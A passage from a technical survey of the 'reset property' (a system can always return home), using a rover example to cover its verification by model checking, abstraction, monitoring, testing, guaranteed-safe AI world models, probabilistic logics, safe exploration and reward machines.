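The reset requirement in res_arbiter is AG EFG(no grants), which is stronger than AG EF(no grants) because it must always remain possible to stop granting forever. With only this requirement, the game-based tool did much better than the CTL\* tool. It did worse on specifications with many E subformulas. The translation did not make any of the systems larger. Bloem and colleagues conclude that the method is practical for specifications with few such subformulas, though they tested only a small set.

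Amram, Maoz and Pistiner (2021) extend the specification language instead of translating the reset property into it. They start from GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a system must meet certain guarantees as long as its environment meets certain assumptions. GR(1) is popular because synthesis takes only polynomial time in the number of states. Their extension, GR(1)\*, adds existential guarantees, which require that something can happen, and some of these cannot be expressed in LTL. The motivation was use cases, which describe what a user should be able to do. Their synthesis algorithm has the same time complexity as GR(1)'s. However, the specification has to fit this restricted form, and an ordinary LTL tool cannot read it.

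### Why the theorem still holds

The theorem concerns a single LTL formula that must be correct for every system, with the system's original labels and all its runs. Each method drops part of this requirement. For example, once the states carry the label can_return, R1 and R2 no longer have the same traces, because Ditch lacks the label. The proof by removing behaviour also fails. Deleting the step from Field to Dock removes the label from Field, so the traces of R3 are no longer traces of R1.

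The questions about individual states depend on the list of states, and half of them require reversing the verdict. Under strong fairness, the run in which the rover stays in Field forever is fair in R3 but unfair in R1, so R3 has a fair run that R1 lacks. Lamport's proof uses the particular system's specification. The return procedure and the synthesis outputs change the system itself. GR(1)\* goes beyond LTL.

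| Situation | Suitable method | Main cost | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool can export its states and steps | can_return | a new search after every change | the reset property fails |
| The model is small and every state has its own label | two questions per state | many separate checks | the reset property fails |
| The model is finite and the tool supports strong fairness of transitions | GF home under fairness | a fairness condition for each transition | the reset property fails |
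| The model is infinite | Lamport's proof method | finding M and writing a proof | possibly just a poor choice of M |
| The product needs a recall function | return procedure | up to twice as many states | this procedure fails, though another may work |
| The system does not exist yet and the synthesis tool accepts LTL | translation by Bloem and colleagues | a much longer formula | no system exists, if k was large enough |
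| The system does not exist yet and the specification fits GR(1)\* | algorithm by Amram and colleagues | a specialised tool | no system meets the specification |

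## What refinement, abstraction, monitoring and testing do to the reset property

Engineers usually prove things about a design or a simplified model, not the finished product. They then build a system from it, test the result and monitor it in use. Standard theorems let them transfer a verdict from one stage to the next, but most of these theorems are about traces. They preserve verdicts on LTL formulas, while a verdict on AG EF home can change at any stage.

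### Refinement: building less than the design allows

A design leaves some choices open, and the builder may settle them by dropping behaviour. The resulting system *refines* the design, in the sense of *trace inclusion*, if every trace of the system is also a trace of the design. The system then satisfies every linear-time property that the design satisfies.

R3 refines R1 in this sense. Suppose a team checks AG EF home on R1 and passes the design to a supplier, whose motor turns out to be too weak for the climb back from the field. The supplier's rover, R3, never does anything the design forbids, but it can't come home. Requiring equal traces instead of trace inclusion would not help, because R2 has the same traces as R1 but also has a ditch.

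*The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010) recommends choosing a refinement relation by the properties it must preserve, and does this for several kinds of linear-time property. A relation that preserves the reset property must compare what is still possible after each trace.

*Possible-futures equivalence* preserves the reset property. *On the Axiomatisability of Parallel Composition* (2021) defines two systems as equivalent in this sense if the same traces lead them to states that are themselves trace equivalent. If one system can reach a trap, the other can reach a state with the same future traces. None of these contains "home", so that state is a trap too. R1 and R2 are not equivalent, because the trace {home}, ∅, ∅ can take R2 to Ditch, and no state of R1 has the same future traces as Ditch.

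Refinement only needs a comparison that works in one direction. *On Finite Bases for Weak Semantics* (2008) defines such a relation using *impossible futures*. An impossible future is a trace paired with a set of continuations, where the trace can lead to a state from which none of the continuations is possible. To refine a design, a system must have the same traces as the design and no impossible futures that the design lacks. When the relation is applied to labels, R1 refines R2, but R2 does not refine R1. A supplier may therefore remove the ditch from a design but not add one. The relation is stricter than necessary, because it rejects a rover that can always get home and differs from R1 only in being unable to stay in the field.

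If the system keeps the design's states, the numbers from the backward search give a simpler rule. The supplier may delete any steps as long as each reachable non-home state keeps a step to a lower-numbered state. In R1, Dock has the number 0 and Field has 1, so deleting the step from Field to itself is harmless, but deleting the step from Field to Dock breaks the rule.

Choosing a policy is also a form of refinement. A policy that drives the rover to Field and keeps it there reduces R1 to a single run, and the resulting system lacks the reset property. Yet an operator who overrides the policy could still bring the rover home. If the requirement is about such overrides, the check needs two graphs, one for the forward search with only the steps the policy can produce, and one for the backward search with every step the rover could take.

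### Abstraction: merging states that differ in their options

Abstraction makes a large model manageable by merging states into groups. In the usual construction, the abstract model has a step from one group to another if at least one state in the first group has a step to a state in the second. Every run of the real system then has a counterpart in the abstract model, so an LTL formula that is true of the abstract model is also true of the real system.

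In R2, Field and Ditch have the same labels, so an abstraction would naturally merge them into a single state, Away. The step from Field to Dock becomes a step from Away to Dock. The abstract model is then the same as R1 except for names, so it has the reset property even though R2 does not.

The abstract model can also fail the reset property when the real system satisfies it. Suppose a group contains one reachable state and one unreachable state, and only the unreachable one has a step into a trap. The abstract model can then reach the trap even though the real system can't.

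*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) is a common way to automate abstraction. The tool checks a coarse model, and if it finds a counterexample that does not correspond to a real run, it splits some groups and checks again. On R2 this loop would stop immediately with the wrong answer, because the coarse model passes and there is no counterexample.

Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate the problem with a controller for an aircraft's landing gear. If the aircraft loses power in flight with its gear retracted, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever still set to "retract". It then enters a state from which it can never extend the gear unless someone switches the controller off and on. The fault does not appear in normal operation. It violates AG EF extended, which they call a recovery property, but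 CEGAR cannot check properties of this kind. They based the example on a real bug that their tool had found in a machine-code program.

### Two ways to abstract safely

One remedy is to merge only states that have the same options. A *bisimulation* pairs states with the same labels so that whenever one state in a pair has a step, the other has a matching step, and the resulting states are also paired. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same CTL formulas. R1 and R2 are not bisimilar, because the only possible partner for Ditch is Field in R1, and Field has a step to Dock that Ditch can't match. If a rover had two fields with the same routes, merging them would be safe. But bisimulation may allow too few mergers to make the model small enough.

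The other remedy keeps the coarse groups but records two kinds of step. A *may step* leads from one group to another if at least one state in the first group has a step into the second. A *must step* requires every state in the first group to have one. Merging Field and Ditch gives the following model:

| Abstract step | Real states that have the step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dock→Dock | Dock | must |
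| Dock→Away | Dock | must |
| Away→Away | Field and Ditch | must |
| Away→Dock | Field only | may |

Every must step is also a may step. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) gives the general rule for CTL. Must steps establish that an E formula is true or that an A formula is false, and may steps establish that an A formula is true or that an E formula is false.

AG EF home is therefore true if every group that may steps can reach has a path of must steps to home. To see why this is sound, take any reachable state of the real system. May steps reach its group, so a path of must steps leads from that group to home. The real state has a step to some state in the next group on the path, that state has a step into the group after that, and so on until the system is home.

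AG EF home is false if must steps lead from the initial state to a group from which no path of may steps leads home. If neither condition is met, the verdict is "unknown". The model in the table gets this verdict because Away has a may step to Dock but no must step. Splitting Away into Field and Ditch changes the verdict to "false", because must steps then lead from Dock through Field to Ditch, and no path of may steps leads home from Ditch.

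Splitting a group can also lose information. Onderka and Ratschan describe a model of the landing gear controller with a single group containing every state. This group has a must step to itself, because every state has a successor. After a split into "extended" and "retracted", some extended states stay extended and others move to retracted, so the extended group may have no must step. The tool can then no longer prove that some next state exists. Some researchers solved this by allowing must steps that lead to one of several groups, which makes the models more complicated.

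Onderka and Ratschan avoid the problem by splitting inputs instead of states. Their tool starts in the initial state and simulates the controller with unknown inputs, so some bits of later states are unknown. If the verdict is "unknown", the tool replaces an unknown input with separate cases and simulates again. For the landing gear, splitting the first input is enough to expose the bug. They prove that the method never gives a wrong verdict, that a split never turns a definite verdict back into "unknown", and that the method eventually reaches a definite verdict under simple conditions. It works for the whole mu-calculus, which includes the reset property.

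### What a monitor can learn from a run

A *runtime monitor* observes a system while it operates. It sees only a finite part of a run, which can be enough to settle a linear-time property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a finite beginning *definitive* if every way of continuing it gives the same verdict. A visit to the dock definitively satisfies F home, and a collision definitively violates "never collide". No finite beginning is definitive for GF home, because the rover could still keep coming home forever or eventually stop.

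The reset property is even harder to monitor, because even an infinite run would not show whether it holds. The trace of a rover that drives out and stays away forever fits both R1 and R2. Even if the monitor observes the rover's exact position, the run Dock, Field, Field, Field, … fits both R1 and R3.

A 2017 theorem of Francalanza, Aceto and Ingólfsdóttir identifies the branching-time properties whose violations a monitor can detect. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023) restate it for a version of the mu-calculus in *If At First You Don't Succeed*. A correct monitor must never reject a system that has the property, and every system that lacks the property must have some run that makes the monitor reject. Such a monitor exists exactly when the property can be written using only "true", "false", "and", "after every step of a given kind", and greatest fixpoints. The formula for the reset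 property also uses "or", "after some step" and a least fixpoint. No equivalent formula uses only the permitted operators, because a monitor that rejected R3 after some finite run would also have to reject R1, which has the same run.

Achilleos and colleagues then let the monitor combine several runs of the same system, which makes more properties monitorable. For example, suppose a server that can receive a query must not also be able to close the connection at that point. One run that starts with a query and another that starts with a closure together prove a violation. But a monitor still can't detect that an action is impossible. If it rejected a system for being unable to perform an action, it would also wrongly reject the same system with that action added, because the runs that led to the rejection would all still be possible.

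No collection of runs from R3 can prove that the reset property fails, because the same runs could have come from R1, where it holds. Nor can runs from R1 prove that it holds, because they could have come from R2, where it fails.

A monitor needs information about steps that the system did not take. Achilleos and colleagues mention earlier work in which each entry of a trace can also record the steps that were possible at that moment. A record showing that Ditch's only step leads back to Ditch would reveal the trap. A model of the system can also provide this information. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) shows that knowledge of the system can make a property monitorable when observation alone is not enough. For the rover, engineers can use a model to compute the label can_return in advance, and the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the rover enters a state without it. If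 the model is inaccurate, the label may be wrong, and so may the alarm.

Observation can also correct the model by showing the rover taking a step that the model lacks. However, passive observation cannot reveal that the model contains a step the real rover cannot take, because a rover that cannot take the step looks the same as one that can but does not.

### What a test can establish

A tester can do more than a monitor because the tester chooses what to try. If the rover returns from the field during a test, the rest of its run is a route home from each state it visited on the way, so the test proves EF home for those states. It proves nothing about other states. A state includes everything that affects the next step, including battery charge, so a return with the battery at 60% does not show that the rover could have returned at 10%.

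To confirm the reset property by testing, a tester must return successfully from every reachable state, which requires a complete list of those states. To refute it, the tester must show that no return is possible from some reachable state. Even a thousand failed attempts from one state do not prove this if the outcome can vary, since the next attempt might succeed.

Testing can decide whether the reset property holds if the system is finite, the tester can recognise each state, and each command always has the same effect in the same state. Under these strong assumptions, trying every command in every reachable state reveals the whole transition system. With 1,000 reachable states and five commands, this takes 5,000 successful trials, plus the moves needed to get from one state to another. A physical test may end at the first trap, because the rover can't get out to continue. A simulator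 that can save and restore its state avoids this and lets the tester try several continuations from the same point, but the result then applies to the simulator rather than the rover.

In the theory of processes, "testing" can also mean comparing processes by all their possible runs. *May testing* requires only that some run succeed. *An intensionally fully-abstract sheaf model for π* (2017) defines *fair testing*, which requires that success remain reachable from every state the process and its test can reach together. This requirement has the same form as the reset property, so no finite series of ordinary tests can establish it in general.

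### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Guaranteed-safe AI* is a proposal to give AI systems safety guarantees like those in other safety-critical engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

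The framework can accommodate the reset property because a specification need not evaluate one run at a time. Formally, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model, so it could assign 1 if the reset property holds and 0 otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one possible language, along with linear inequalities between probabilities of reaching certain states, counterfactual queries, and properties that compare several runs.

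The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funding body, supports a research programme based on these ideas. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), suggests certificates for combinations of linear inequalities between the probabilities of facts at different times, where the combinations can include "or" and begin with "for all". If "for all" may range over the reachable states, these combinations can express the reset property of a finite system with n states: from each state, the probability of being home is positive now, or after one step, or after two, and so on up to n − 1. The call treats a richer probabilistic temporal logic as optional and lists the probabilistic mu-calculus among the approaches it welcomes.

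The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a broader set of tools, which would also cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries" without choosing a logic. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. R2 can satisfy such a bound unless the specification counts being stuck in a ditch as harm.

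The available certificates also tend to address properties of single runs. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) surveys one family, which is used to prove lower bounds on the probability that a run satisfies a specification. The specification can be reaching a goal, avoiding danger, eventually staying in a region, or any property that an ω-automaton can define. None of these linear-time properties is equivalent to AG EF home.

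### Return paths that exist only in the model

The choice of language is easier to fix than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all relevant future effects of the AI system and, where feasible, to *overapproximate* them conservatively, so that it allows any behaviour that can't be ruled out. This is safe for "never collide", since extra behaviour can only make the property harder to prove. It can be unsafe for the reset property, because the extra behaviour may include a path back to the reset state that the real system lacks.

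Suppose nobody knows whether the rover can cross the sand between Field and Dock. An overapproximating model includes the crossing, so it is R1 and satisfies the reset property. If the sand is too soft to cross, the real system is R3. A cautious model would include the crossing among the may steps, used to find where the rover might go, but not among the must steps, used to find routes home.

Proving that a world model is sound does not guarantee that it gives the right verdict on the reset property. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of the laws of physics. In their definition, the abstract model must allow everything the real dynamics can do, but it may also allow behavior that the real dynamics cannot produce. Merging Field and Ditch meets this condition. In its 2024 call, ARIA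 asks for a language that can express three relations between models: exact simulation, including bisimulation; sound abstraction; and approximate similarity. Of these, only bisimulation guarantees that a verdict on the reset property carries over from one model to the other.

Learned models can introduce false return paths in several ways:

- A network that compresses camera images may represent Field and Ditch by the same internal state, which merges them.
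- A model trained on many successful returns may predict a return from the ditch too, especially if few rovers in the training data ever fell into one.
- A network that predicts probabilities for the next state often gives every state at least a tiny positive probability. Every state then has a step home, so the reset property holds trivially. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold removes these steps, but the verdict then depends on the threshold.

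*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent methods for learning models with a measurable error. A model with a small error is useful for many purposes, but one transition out of the ditch that doesn't exist in the real system is enough to make the reset property hold in the model when it is actually false.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved to satisfy a specification over those steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 90%. The calculation works for properties of the run because it covers the steps the system takes. The reset property also depends on steps the system never takes, which the calculation doesn't cover.

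One part of the framework does handle uncertainty correctly. The verifier can consider a class of models and require the specification to hold in each, instead of putting every conceivable step into one model. If the class contains R1 and R3, the reset property fails in R3, so the verifier rejects the design. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar treatment of people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The verifier would have to check every behaviour that the model allows for them. A route home that depends on a passer-by towing the rover then doesn't count, because the passer-by might refuse.

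The proposal also includes runtime monitors, which check whether observations fit the world model and can hand control to a backup system. If the model is R1 but the world is R2, no observation of a rover in the ditch contradicts the model until someone tries to drive it out.

The backup system is more promising because engineers can verify how it behaves, rather than whether a return is possible. The backup acts as the return procedure, and it must satisfy G(request implies F home), where the request is a takeover. If this is proved in an overapproximating model, it also holds for the real rover. Engineers must separately check at each stage that the backup can take over in every reachable state.

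### A checklist for the pipeline

The table gives conditions under which a verdict on AG EF home survives each stage. Any numbers in it are those from the backward search.

| Stage | A pass survives if | A failure survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement that only deletes steps | every reachable state except home states keeps a step to a state with a lower number | the system can still reach the trap |
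| Choice of a policy | the rover can still take the steps home when someone overrides the policy | the policy can still lead into the trap |
| Merging states | may steps determine what is reachable, and must steps lead home from there | must steps lead into the trap, and no may step leads out |
| World model | it omits no real step, and its routes home all exist in reality | its path into the trap exists in reality, and it omits no real step out |
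| Monitoring | the monitor recognises the current state, and can_return comes from a model that meets the conditions above | the same conditions hold |
| Testing | the rover has returned from every reachable state, and the system has not changed since | the tester has ruled out every route home from a state that the rover can reach |

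## Ability to return when steps have probabilities

A rover's wheels may slip, so the command "drive home" may work only some of the time. In an MDP, the policy chooses the actions and chance decides where they lead. The requirement that the rover can always return then has two possible meanings:

- *Return under the policy*: from every state that the rover can reach under its policy, the same policy has a positive chance of bringing it home.
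- *Return by override*: from each of those states, some policy has a positive chance of bringing it home, even if the current one does not.

In R1, a policy that drives out and then stays in Field fails return under the policy but satisfies return by override. An operator could switch the rover to the action "drive home", which takes it to Dock with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in Field.

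Return by override covers only the states that the current policy can reach. If we extend it to every state that some choice of actions can reach, it becomes the reset property of the transition system with its probabilities removed.

### Finite Markov chains

Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, a transition system in which every step has a fixed probability. If the policy has a memory, such as a count of the steps since the last visit home, the states of the chain must include it. Return under the policy is the property AG EF home of this chain, where only steps with positive probability count. For finite chains, LTL can settle it after all:

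In a finite Markov chain, AG EF home holds exactly when GF home has probability 1.

For one direction, suppose that AG EF home fails. Then some finite path leads into a trap. The path's probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. No run that starts with this path reaches home after entering the trap, so GF home has probability below 1.

For the other direction, suppose AG EF home holds. Let n be the number of reachable states and p the smallest positive probability of any step. From every reachable state, the shortest route home has fewer than n steps, so the rover takes it with probability at least pⁿ. Whatever has happened so far, the chance of missing home during the next n steps is therefore at most 1 − pⁿ, and the chance of missing it for k such periods in a row is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ. This bound tends to 0 as k grows, so after any moment the rover comes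 home again with probability 1. Since there are countably many moments, the probability that the visits ever stop is 0.

In R1, the run that stays in Field forever is still possible, but if the policy keeps trying to drive home, this run has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × …, which is 0. R1 and R2 have the same traces, but they can differ in the probability of GF home. If each trip in R2 ends in the ditch with probability 0.01 and at the dock otherwise, the rover makes 100 trips on average and then stays in the ditch, so GF home has probability 0. Strong fairness gives the same test for finite systems without probabilities, because almost every run of a finite chain is strongly fair.

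Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, proves a more general result using components without an exit. A run of a finite chain almost surely enters one of these components and then visits all its states infinitely often. The probability of GF home is therefore the probability of entering one that contains a home state. For example, if the rover's only trip leads to a garage labelled "home" with probability 0.7 and to a ditch with probability 0.3, and it can leave neither, then GF home has probability 0.7.

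### The formula in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces CTL's A and E with bounds on probabilities. Katoen proves that P>0(F a) is equivalent to EF a, because every finite route has a positive probability, and that P=1(G a) is equivalent to AG a. Both equivalences also hold in infinite chains. The reset property is therefore

P=1(G P>0(F home))

If we change the inner bound to get P=1(G P=1(F home)), the formula requires GF home to have probability 1. In a finite chain, this formula is equivalent to the original one.

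Some CTL operators have no such counterpart. For example, P=1(F home) is weaker than AF home. A rover in Field that gets home with probability 0.9 at each attempt satisfies P=1(F home) but not AF home, because it could slip every time.

The model checker PRISM accepts the query `P>=1 [ G F "home" ]` directly, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. On a Markov chain, this checks return under the policy. On an MDP, however, a bound must hold for every policy, so the query fails for R1 because of the policy that stays in Field. The query `P>0 [ F "home" ]` fails at Field for the same reason. To ask whether some policy could bring the rover home, one has to use a negation:

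`!(P<=0 [ F "home" ])`

This is true at a state exactly when some policy has a nonzero chance of getting home from there. Alternatively, `Pmax=? [ F "home" ]` returns the best chance that any policy has.

### A random walk that may never come home

In an infinite chain, home can always be reachable even though the rover will probably never return. The endless road again has posts numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with home at post 0, but this time a strong wind moves the rover. From post 0 it always goes to post 1. From any other post it moves one post further away with probability 2/3 and one post back with probability 1/3. AG EF home holds because from post n the rover can take n steps back in a row, with probability (1/3)ⁿ.

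Let q be the probability that a rover at post 1 ever gets home. It may step back at once, with probability 1/3. Otherwise it goes to post 2 and has to get back to post 1 and then to post 0, each with probability q. Therefore

q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1. If q were 1, the rover would come home infinitely often. But away from home it moves outward by a third of a post per step on average, so it eventually leaves for good. Therefore q = 1/2, which means that each time the rover leaves home, it has an even chance of ever returning. It returns at least k times with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and infinitely often with probability 0.

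The proof for finite chains fails here because the chance of getting home has no positive lower bound. From post n the chance is (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a billion at post 30.

*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) uses a similar walk, the gambler's ruin problem, in which the gambler stops at 0. If each step goes up with probability x, the chance of reaching 0 from 1 is (1 − x)/x when x is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. AG EF home depends only on which steps are possible, so it has the same truth value for every x strictly between 0 and 1. Katoen uses this to prove that no CTL formula is equivalent to P=1(F a) in all chains. A walk with x = 1/4 and one with x = 3/4 satisfy the same CTL formulas, but only the first reaches 0 with probability 1.

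Some infinite chains do behave like finite ones. Abdulla and colleagues call a chain *decisive* for a set of target states if a run almost surely reaches either a target or a state from which no target is reachable. They prove that, in every chain, AG EF home holds if GF home has probability 1, and that the converse holds in decisive chains. A chain is decisive, for example, if there is a fixed α > 0 such that the chance of reaching a target from each state is either 0 or at least α.

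Petri nets whose transitions fire at random according to fixed weights are decisive if adding tokens to a home marking always gives another home marking. An algorithm can decide whether such a net almost surely reaches home infinitely often, because this is equivalent to AG EF home. Abdulla and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether such a net almost surely reaches home at least once, which is surprising because this seems like the easier question.

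A finite MDP can also produce an infinite chain if the policy has unlimited memory. Suppose "drive home" always works, but the rover in Field chooses it with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The rover always has a positive chance of coming home, yet the probability that it stays in Field forever is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which is 1/2.

### What it costs to keep coming home

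If the policy has a finite memory, return under the policy means the rover almost surely comes home again and again. The distinction between the ability to return and actual return then disappears, and the rover has to spend time on the trips. Return by override preserves the distinction.

Suppose that each step of work in the field gives a reward of 1 and a round trip home takes 10 steps with no reward. An agent that goes home after every N working steps averages a reward of N/(N + 10) per step, which is 0.5 for N = 10, 0.9 for N = 90 and 0.99 for N = 990. An agent that works forever but could always return home averages 1.0.

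| Policy | Return under the policy | Return by override | Long-run pay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work forever, with the way home open | no | yes | 1.0 |
| Go home after every 90 working steps | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| After each working step, go home with probability 1/90 | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| Work for 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on between trips | yes | yes | approaches 1.0 |

The last policy loses no average reward in the long run because GF home sets no deadline for returning. After 1,000 trips it has worked 500,500 steps and travelled 10,000, so its average reward is about 0.98 per step, and this keeps rising towards 1.0. The policy needs unlimited memory to count ever longer stretches of work. With finite memory, an agent that satisfies GF home can get as close to 1.0 as its designer likes but cannot reach it. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*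 (2011) gives a related example with two kinds of reward, where only a policy with infinite memory can achieve the best combination of averages.

An engineer who wants the rover to come home regularly is unlikely to accept trips that become increasingly rare. Adding a deadline rules out this policy and makes the loss unavoidable. If the engineer only wants to be able to recall the rover, there is no reason to require these trips.

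### Why a positive chance is a weak guarantee

A return probability of one in a billion counts as a positive chance. Suppose a rover works in a field and its only way home crosses a gorge. The crossing succeeds with probability one in a billion, and otherwise the rover falls in and stays there. The current policy never attempts the crossing, so under it the rover can reach only the dock and the field. Return by override holds at both, although recalling the rover from the field would almost certainly destroy it.

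The reset property of the whole MDP rules this out, because some policy can reach the bottom of the gorge, which is a trap. In a finite MDP, the reset property also guarantees that, from every reachable state, some policy gets home with probability 1. One such policy always chooses an action that may lead to a state with a lower number in the backward search. This produces a finite chain in which home always remains reachable, so the theorem about finite chains applies.

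Even a return with probability 1 may be of little use, because it can take arbitrarily long. If a rover stuck in sand has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting free at each attempt, it almost surely gets free eventually, but needs a billion attempts on average. With 10,000 attempts, its chance is about one in 100,000.

Waits can be long even without such small probabilities. Suppose the windy road ends at post 50, where the rover stays put whenever the wind would carry it further. The chain is now finite, so the rover comes home infinitely often with probability 1. But the average time between visits home is 3 × 2⁵⁰ − 2 steps, which is more than 100 million years at one step per second.

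A stronger requirement sets a threshold, such as a 99% chance of return from every state that the current policy can reach. The rover beside the gorge then fails return by override. For return under the policy in a finite chain, however, a threshold alone changes nothing. If every reachable state has at least some positive chance of return, AG EF home holds, so all these chances are already 1. The threshold becomes useful together with a deadline:

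P=1(G P≥0.99(F≤100 home))

This requires the rover to have at least a 99% chance of getting home within 100 steps from every state it reaches. In PRISM, `!(P<0.99 [ F<=100 "home" ])` is true in a state of an MDP if some policy gives the rover that chance from there. Lowering the outer bound from 1 to 0.999 would allow a risk of up to 0.1% that the rover ever enters a state where its chance is lower.

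All these probabilities assume that the environment is indifferent, whereas an uncooperative one can refuse the path home every time.

### Return thresholds in safe exploration

Thresholds are especially relevant to an agent that is still learning how its environment works. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) notes that most exploration algorithms assume an *ergodic* environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that cannot fly again after a crash. Requiring a guaranteed return would be too strict for most environments, since there is usually a tiny chance of an irreparable accident.

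They therefore call a policy *δ-safe* if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random time T, some separate return policy can take over and get the agent home with probability at least δ. This is a version of return by override, but the probability is an average over the recall time, the outcomes of actions and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

Because of the averaging, δ-safety does not guarantee a good chance of return from every state. Suppose that the operator recalls the rover with probability 0.001 at each step and that the way home is safe for the first 4,000 steps. A policy that then drives the rover into a crater is still 0.98-safe, because the operator recalls the rover before then with a probability of about 0.982. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm replans after every step, so the agent need not carry out such a plan, but the definition allows it.

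The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible, not just a separate policy for each. For example, an agent may know that exactly one of two roads leads home but not which one. A return policy exists in either case, but the agent can't tell which to use.

Averaging the possible environments into one model is also unsafe. Suppose the road home is either open or blocked, with equal probability, and stays that way. In the averaged model, each attempt to drive home succeeds with probability 1/2, so a rover that keeps trying almost surely gets home. In reality, its chance is only 1/2, however often it tries.

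Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds a good return policy, with penalties for uncertain steps, and then finds the best exploration policy that meets the threshold. The penalties make the algorithm cautious, and in one small example it counted a 20% risk of being unable to return as 40%.

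They tested the algorithm by simulating a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily get trapped in a crater. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured the rover's learning as the reduction in *entropy*, a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
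|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. At a threshold of 1.0, safe exploration was impossible. Applying the 0.98 threshold to the averaged model worked as badly as having no threshold. Here, staying able to return helped the rover do its job, unlike in the example with the unpaid trips.

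Later methods often put the threshold on the whole learning process instead of on a recall. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) visits a state only if it classifies the state as safe with high probability and can safely return from it to states it had already classified as safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) developed a faster method of this kind in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. It uses noisy measurements to estimate how safe each state is, then searches backward through the states it has certified as safe. The agent enters a new state only if this search finds a way back.

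Murali and colleagues prove that, with at least a chosen probability, their agent never enters an unsafe state. On test grids and Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no safety violations. However, the method assumes that every action has a known and certain result, and that only the safety and rewards of states are unknown. Its guarantee therefore does not cover a slipping wheel.

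*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap for robots that may skid or push unfamiliar objects. The robot may visit a state only if it has a guaranteed way back to its initial safe set that passes only through states it considers safe. It must also be able to reach the new state without risking an outcome from which it could not return. The method still requires the probability of each outcome in advance and learns only which states are safe.

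## Why reward machines cannot reward the ability to return

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy by trying actions and receiving a number, the *reward*, after each step. The designer writes the reward, and a training algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. To train a rover that an operator can always call home, the designer needs a reward that favours policies which keep a way home open. No reward that depends only on the run can do this in every environment, for much the same reason that LTL cannot express the reset property.

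The difficulty is with return by override, which requires that a path home always exist but not that the current policy take it. Return under the policy is easier to reward because, in a finite Markov chain, it means that GF home has probability 1.

### How a reward machine works

Most training algorithms assume that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many tasks need a reward that also depends on what happened earlier. For example, an agent that has to bring coffee to an office should be rewarded for arriving there only if it has already picked up the coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Reward Machines* to explain reward machines, which they first proposed in 2018.

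A *reward machine* has its own finite set of states. After each step the agent takes, the machine reads the labels that are now true, outputs a reward and moves to its next state. The machine below rewards a rover for each rock sample it brings home. The machine starts in the state Empty, and the label "sample" is true wherever the rover picks up a rock.

| Machine state | Labels include | Next machine state | Reward |
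|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | sample | Loaded | 0 |
| Empty | no sample | Empty | 0 |
| Loaded | home | Empty | 1 |
| Loaded | no home | Loaded | 0 |

A rover earns 1 for arriving home with a sample and nothing for arriving without one, even if the last step is the same. The reward is therefore not Markovian in the rover's state, but it is Markovian in the pair of the rover's state and the machine's state. An ordinary training algorithm can treat these pairs as the states of a larger MDP, called the *product*. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy earns the same expected total in the product as in the original task.

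In their general definition, each machine state supplies a reward function of the agent's state, action and next state, so the reward can depend on details that the labels omit. A reward machine still has finite memory, so its reward cannot depend on the exact number of times the rover has visited a place. This limit is not why the ability to return is hard to reward, because the proof below also covers rewards with unlimited memory.

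### From an LTL formula to a training objective

A designer can also write an LTL formula and let software derive the reward. There are four steps:

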